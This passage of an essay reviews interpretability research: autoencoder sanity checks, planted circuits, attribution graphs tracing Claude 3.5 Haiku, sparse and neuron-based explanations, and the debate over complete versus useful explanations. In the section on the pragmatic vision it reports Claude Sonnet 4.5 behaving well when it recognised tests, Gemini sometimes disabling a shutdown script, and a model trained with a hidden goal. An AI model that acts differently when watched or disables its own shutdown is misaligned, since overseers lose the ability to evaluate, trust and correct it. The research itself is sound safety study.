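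Features from the trained and random versions got similar scores in the largest model, but the random versions did worse in the smallest models. Scores were close to chance in a control that replaced each word's representation with fresh noise every time the word appeared, so the test does not give high scores to everything. Heap and colleagues suggest that ordinary text already has structure that autoencoders can pick up, and that random networks preserve or even strengthen it.

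The features in the random networks mostly responded to one or a few words, while those in the trained networks became less tied to single words in later layers. A feature that responds only to the word "river" can be easy to interpret without revealing anything the network has learned. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score is not evidence that autoencoders find more in trained networks than in random ones. They don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more.

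In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a test much like a modeller's recovery test. They mixed 3,200 known features into artificial activations of 100 numbers each, with about 20 features active at a time and some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43 per cent.

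Researchers compared ordinary autoencoders trained on real language models with versions that had some parts fixed at random values or kept close to their random starting values. The constrained versions scored 0.87 for readability, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones. When researchers used the features to edit the model's knowledge, the constrained versions scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. Real features may be less independent than the artificial ones. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) offers more realistic data, with correlated features arranged in hierarchies. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses a set with 16,384 known features to check whether common quality scores rise as autoencoders recover those features better.

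### Whether planted mechanisms are too clean

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are very small and perform only one task each. They argue that a method that fails on such simple networks won't work on large language models. But networks with planted circuits can be difficult in ways that ordinary ones aren't. The team found that theirs had very small gradients, possibly because they had trained them to perfect agreement, and this may be why some gradient-based methods did badly. A poor score could therefore reflect how the researchers planted the circuit.

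The planted circuit may not be the whole mechanism. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with zeros, parts outside the circuit affected the output. They suggest the circuits might not be entirely correct, but note that many researchers consider tests with zeros unreliable. Planting can also fail altogether. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applied InterpBench's training method to 30 more programs and kept only eight of the resulting networks. If mechanisms that are easy to plant are also easy to find, this selection will make search methods look better than they are.

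In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) reversed Tracr's approach by extracting programs from small trained transformers. They often recovered simple programs from networks that could handle longer inputs than they had seen in training. This is good evidence that training, too, can produce simple mechanisms for well-defined tasks. But even GPT-2 small is messier, since it has backup heads and is sensitive to whether John gives a bone or a snack.

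A compromise is to plant a behaviour in a real language model. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) adds small trainable components to a model and trains only some of them on examples of one chosen behaviour. Researchers can then check whether a search method locates the behaviour among those components, in a model that has also learned many other things. Researchers still don't know which of those components produce the behaviour or what steps they carry out, because training determines that.

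## Attempts to explain a whole language model

Most of the circuits described so far carry out one behaviour in a small network. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method for tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, produces its next word. They use the same set of parts to explain the model's output on every text they study, much as Newell wanted psychologists to use one set of mechanisms for every task. Other researchers have since trained networks that are simpler from the start, or gone back to studying a network's own neurons. Researchers disagree about whether to keep aiming for a complete explanation.

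### A readable copy

A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between words, and layers of neurons, which process the information at each word. Single neurons often respond to several apparently unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a replacement model, a more readable copy of the network that keeps the attention layers but replaces the neurons with features. Each feature reads the network's activations at one layer and can add to the output of that layer and all later ones. Training penalises the copy for departing from the original neurons' output and for using many features at once. The largest copy of the language model Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at each word or piece of a word.

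Ameisen and colleagues tested how well such a copy works alone by running one of a smaller, 18-layer model. Its most likely next word matched the original's 50 per cent of the time. The test left out words that the original got wrong or that were very easy to predict, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text. Still, a copy that often gives a different answer can't explain the original by itself. The copy of Haiku is less exact, with a reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent, compared with 11.5 per cent for the copy of the smaller model.

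They therefore build a corrected copy for each text. They add an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce the original's activations, and they fix the attention patterns at their values from the original run. The corrected copy then gives exactly the same output as the original. The error terms would produce this match however poor the features were, so it is not evidence for the features.

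What the corrected copy provides is a simple account of where each feature's activity comes from. Its input is a sum:

h = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + e

Each a is the activation of an earlier feature, w is the strength of its connection, and e is the contribution of the error terms. To use invented numbers, suppose a feature for saying "Austin" receives 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 from a Texas feature, 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 from a feature for saying a capital, and 0.8 from error terms. The total is 4.0, and the features account for 80 per cent of it. The other 0.8 is unexplained because error terms have no inputs.

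A researcher can also use the sum to predict the effect of changing the Texas feature's activation from 4 to −4. Its contribution falls from 2.0 to −2.0, the total falls to zero, and the Austin feature should switch off. This assumes that the error stays at 0.8, but in the real network, whatever the error term stands for may also depend on the Texas feature.

An attribution graph shows all these contributions, from the words of the text to the model's output. Even a short text can produce millions of connections, so an algorithm removes the least influential parts. It typically cuts the number of features and other nodes to a tenth while losing about 20 per cent of the explained behaviour. Because hundreds of nodes may remain, researchers then group features with similar roles by hand.

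### Two steps to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The graph contained both routes. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to favour "Austin", and a more direct path ran from Dallas to the answer.

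Lindsey and colleagues tested the longer route in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, Haiku gave words that were not capitals. They then replaced the Texas features with California features, found using a similar sentence about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

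The swap is the best evidence for the two steps, since a memorised link from Dallas to Austin gives no reason to expect Sacramento. Some swaps with places that are not US states worked only when the researchers activated the new features more strongly. The intermediate step may therefore represent US states more readily than other places.

### Adding without carrying

Ameisen and colleagues also traced how Haiku adds 36 and 59. Haiku seems to combine two paths rather than carry digits or look up the whole answer in a table. One path uses a small table for final digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair, which favours answers ending in 5. The other path estimates that the sum is around 92, and this estimate takes the place of carrying. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, so together the two paths give the right answer.

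When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku confidently answered 98. The tens digit didn't change, and 8 is the last digit of 9 plus 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the final 9 should have given 92, from 6 plus 6, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the particular digits. The graph correctly predicted which path each intervention would damage, but not what answer the damaged model would give.

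Addition is also a useful test case because researchers can run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and see when each feature is active. Doing so exposed several wrong labels. For example, the team had used ordinary text to label the feature for 6 plus 9, and had labeled it as a feature for any sum ending in 5. Labels for vaguer concepts, such as the many kinds of refusal, are probably less accurate, and nobody can check them against a complete list of cases.

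### How far the graphs hold up

In more systematic tests, Ameisen and colleagues found that the influence of one feature on another in a graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect of switching off the first feature in the original model. They then made the same changes in the corrected copy and in the original, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction). Over further layers they diverged considerably, more in size than in direction. Larger copies reproduce activations better, but they matched the original's effects slightly less well in direction and clearly less well in size, so a closer fit to the activations didn't make the copy's mechanism more like the original's.

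The tests in the published examples are less demanding. Lindsey and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features, kept attention fixed, and reported the range of layers where the change had the largest effect. Their method of changing features automatically produces some of the effects on other features, so they relied most on changes in the model's output. They also chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects, which removed one opportunity to fit the explanation to the results.

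Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and they cover only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. In one example, Haiku ended the second line of a couplet with "rabbit" to rhyme with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku began writing the second line, and interventions there changed which word it was likely to end with. But they found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Haiku may not always plan, or the copy may lack the features that would show it.

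The largest omission is attention. When Haiku chose 1945 from three possible dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer to a feature that marks the correct option. It didn't show how the model identified that option, because this happened in the attention patterns, which the method takes as given. Error terms can hide as much. Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so nobody could trace the refusal to its cause. The graphs also omit inactive features, although a model sometimes answers a question because something has switched off the features that would make it decline.

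### Networks with few connections

Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI avoided needing a copy by training new language models in which nearly all connections have a weight of zero. Each neuron can then interact with only a few others, so the circuit for a behaviour should be small enough to follow. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Gao compares the results with the 26-head circuit for Mary and John in GPT-2 small. Each head has 64 channels, and the circuit leaves the layers of neurons unexplained. In the sparse models, about half a dozen channels and neurons can explain a behaviour of roughly similar complexity.

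Gao's group also used a harder test of faithfulness. They replaced everything outside the circuit with its average over all the training text, which contains less information about the task than the average over similar sentences that Wang and colleagues used.

These are the cleanest circuits in any language model discussed here, but they come from models that Gao's group built to be interpretable. GPT-2 small may perform the same tasks in a much messier way. Gao acknowledges that this makes the two kinds of model harder to compare, and suggests linking a sparse model's activations to an existing model's on a narrow range of texts. Even in the sparse models, randomly chosen neurons are much harder to interpret than those in the circuits the group isolated. Gao's next target is a fully interpretable counterpart of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018.

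### Back to single neurons

Ameisen and colleagues had also tried using the original model's most active neurons in place of features, and found them less readable and less accurate. In 2026 several groups argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders. About a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects.

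*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), by Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire, estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. A project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI in 2023 estimated that about 1.7 per cent of neurons in an older model were interpretable.

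Better tools and newer models may explain much of this change, but so may a different idea of what counts as one job for a neuron. Cammarata argues that neurons that seem to do unrelated things often acquired those uses in small steps. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. This history is reasonable, but someone who knows only the finished neuron could tell a similar story about many pairs of uses. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on the chosen thresholds.

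In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran tests that neurons could more easily have failed. They used a Qwen model that sends each word to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. Removing all but the strongest 7.8 per cent of activations in the chosen experts raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents then described each neuron. Using these descriptions, another model was 95 per cent accurate at telling text that activates a neuron from random text.

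That is a fairly easy test, since random text rarely has anything to do with, say, the *Titanic*. In a harder test, they replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description. This undid 73 per cent of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion words and word pieces, which would be unlikely if the descriptions were vague or mistaken.

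*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, reports similar findings from a different starting point. Whenever a neuron is active, it adds a multiple of one fixed pattern to the information passing through the model, so Shone and Dunlap judged neurons by what they add as well as by what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 responds both to a question about a password-cracking tool and to one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions have little in common, but in both cases the neuron adds "John", which is correct for both the tool, John the Ripper, and the evangelist.

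Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. Researchers usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

A network can be hard to understand even if each of its neurons is easy to understand. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need at each word to keep the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. This is compatible with Cammarata's claim about what each neuron does, but someone with a perfect label for every neuron in the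 largest model would still have to work out how hundreds of thousands of them produce a single word.

The choice of text matters too. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a response to Goodfire, points out that researchers originally wanted mechanistic interpretability partly to explain and anticipate unexpected, harmful behaviour. A neuron's rare uses hardly affect an average over ordinary text, but they could be important when a model behaves in unexpected and harmful ways.

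### Complete explanations or useful ones

In December 2025 Neel Nanda and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that their team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Their essay, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, argues that researchers should judge their work by whether it helps with a concrete task. The team had spent much of 2024 improving how closely sparse autoencoders reproduced a model's activations, but couldn't tell how useful a somewhat smaller error was. They learned more by applying autoencoders to specific tasks. For example, they had expected classifiers built on autoencoder features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but this turned out to be mostly false.

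The main example comes from Anthropic, which ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found none. The model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a pattern of activity associated with recognising a test, then subtracted that pattern while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. Features from sparse autoencoders, which had taken years of effort to develop, worked no better.

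The result was useful even though nobody knew in detail how Sonnet recognised tests. But it can't validate an account of the mechanism, because many mechanisms might respond to the subtraction in the same way. Nanda and colleagues reply that a task can also test understanding. In one study, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others tried to discover it. In another, which didn't require looking inside the model, Nanda's team asked why Google's Gemini sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether finishing its task took priority. When the team stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, it always complied.

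Gao's essay, published the same month, defends the older aim. Gao compares testing behaviour to finding a bug by printing a few values at a time, and mechanistic understanding to using a proper debugger, which can reveal several false assumptions at once. Safety methods that work for unknown reasons may also stop working without warning, especially in future systems very different from present ones. Gao thinks the field can measure its progress, although every current method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers have devised. Those scores leave plenty of room for improvement, but they are also what one would expect if the aim were out of reach.

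One reader replied to Gao's essay that full understanding is impossible because no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. To be certain of even one answer, a researcher would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network undermines it, and backup parts like those in GPT-2 small make this difficult in practice. The same reader still wanted some people to pursue the ambitious research, since it seems more likely to apply to future systems. Another reader warned that training a model against a useful warning signal encourages the model to hide whatever the signal detects. A deeper understanding of the model might be harder for it to evade.

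In the discussion of the DeepMind essay, a critic objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. The reply was that nearly all progress comes in small, practical steps. Both claims are plausible, but neither determines how much effort reverse engineering deserves. Nanda and colleagues don't want it to stop, and call it one bet among several. But they don't count a more accurate copy of a network as progress until someone has used it to do something that simpler methods can't.

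Anthropic has since moved in the same direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team behind attribution graphs had shifted substantially from its long-term aim of full understanding towards research that could improve safety within 18 months. It shifted because models now solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and some have misbehaved in ways that need investigating soon. These reasons concern urgency and are not evidence that full understanding is impossible.

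The work on neurons may serve both aims. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models.

### Three questions from the architectures

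Anthropic's copy of Haiku does well by Newell's standard of using one set of parts for every task, because it uses the same 30 million features for capitals, sums and poems, and nobody writes rules for any of them. But every graph also needs its own error terms, attention patterns and hand-made groups of features. Researchers group features because many are narrower than the concepts they want to use. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. The group of features for "saying *during*" therefore differs from prompt to prompt, and the explanation depends partly on the judgment of the person who assembles it. Circuits built from neurons need no error terms, because neurons are the network's own parts, but researchers still have to choose which neurons to include in each circuit.

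Some details of a graph come from the tool, a form of the irrelevant specification that Cooper and Shallice found in Soar. On one prompt, the average path from the text to the answer had 2.3 steps when features could write to many layers, and 3.7 when each wrote to only one. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it can hide real steps. On a prompt about capitals, the longer version showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, and the shorter one did not. A detail is more credible if a different tool also finds it. Arora and colleagues, who used no replacement model, also found small groups of neurons that link a city to its state and can change a model's answer. This supports the claim that language models take the two steps, though not every detail of Haiku's graph. Using neurons doesn't remove the problem entirely, because researchers need tools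 to interpret them. Shone and Dunlap read what neurons add with a method called the J-lens, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) had already reported in *Circuits Updates* that noise from some positions in a text distorts the method's readings.

If Haiku had kept answering "Austin" after the swap, that would have refuted the account of Dallas and Austin. It is much less clear what would make Anthropic's researchers give up the idea that features are the basic units of a model's computation, which Lindsey and colleagues call a hypothesis. When a graph makes no sense, they can blame missing features, error terms or attention, and these form a protective belt around the idea. They lacked a satisfying account for three prompts in four, and responded by looking for better features. Tigges and colleagues were more specific, listing three findings that would have counted against neurons: few neurons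 with identifiable roles, strong responses to inputs that no short description covers, and descriptions too vague to predict activity. But they set no figures, so it is unclear whether a 10 per cent rise in loss would have changed their minds. The inneratom-ai group plans to test Cammarata's 90 per cent by labelling neurons independently. The result will mean little unless both sides agree beforehand whether "iy" and "do it yourself" count as one job or two.
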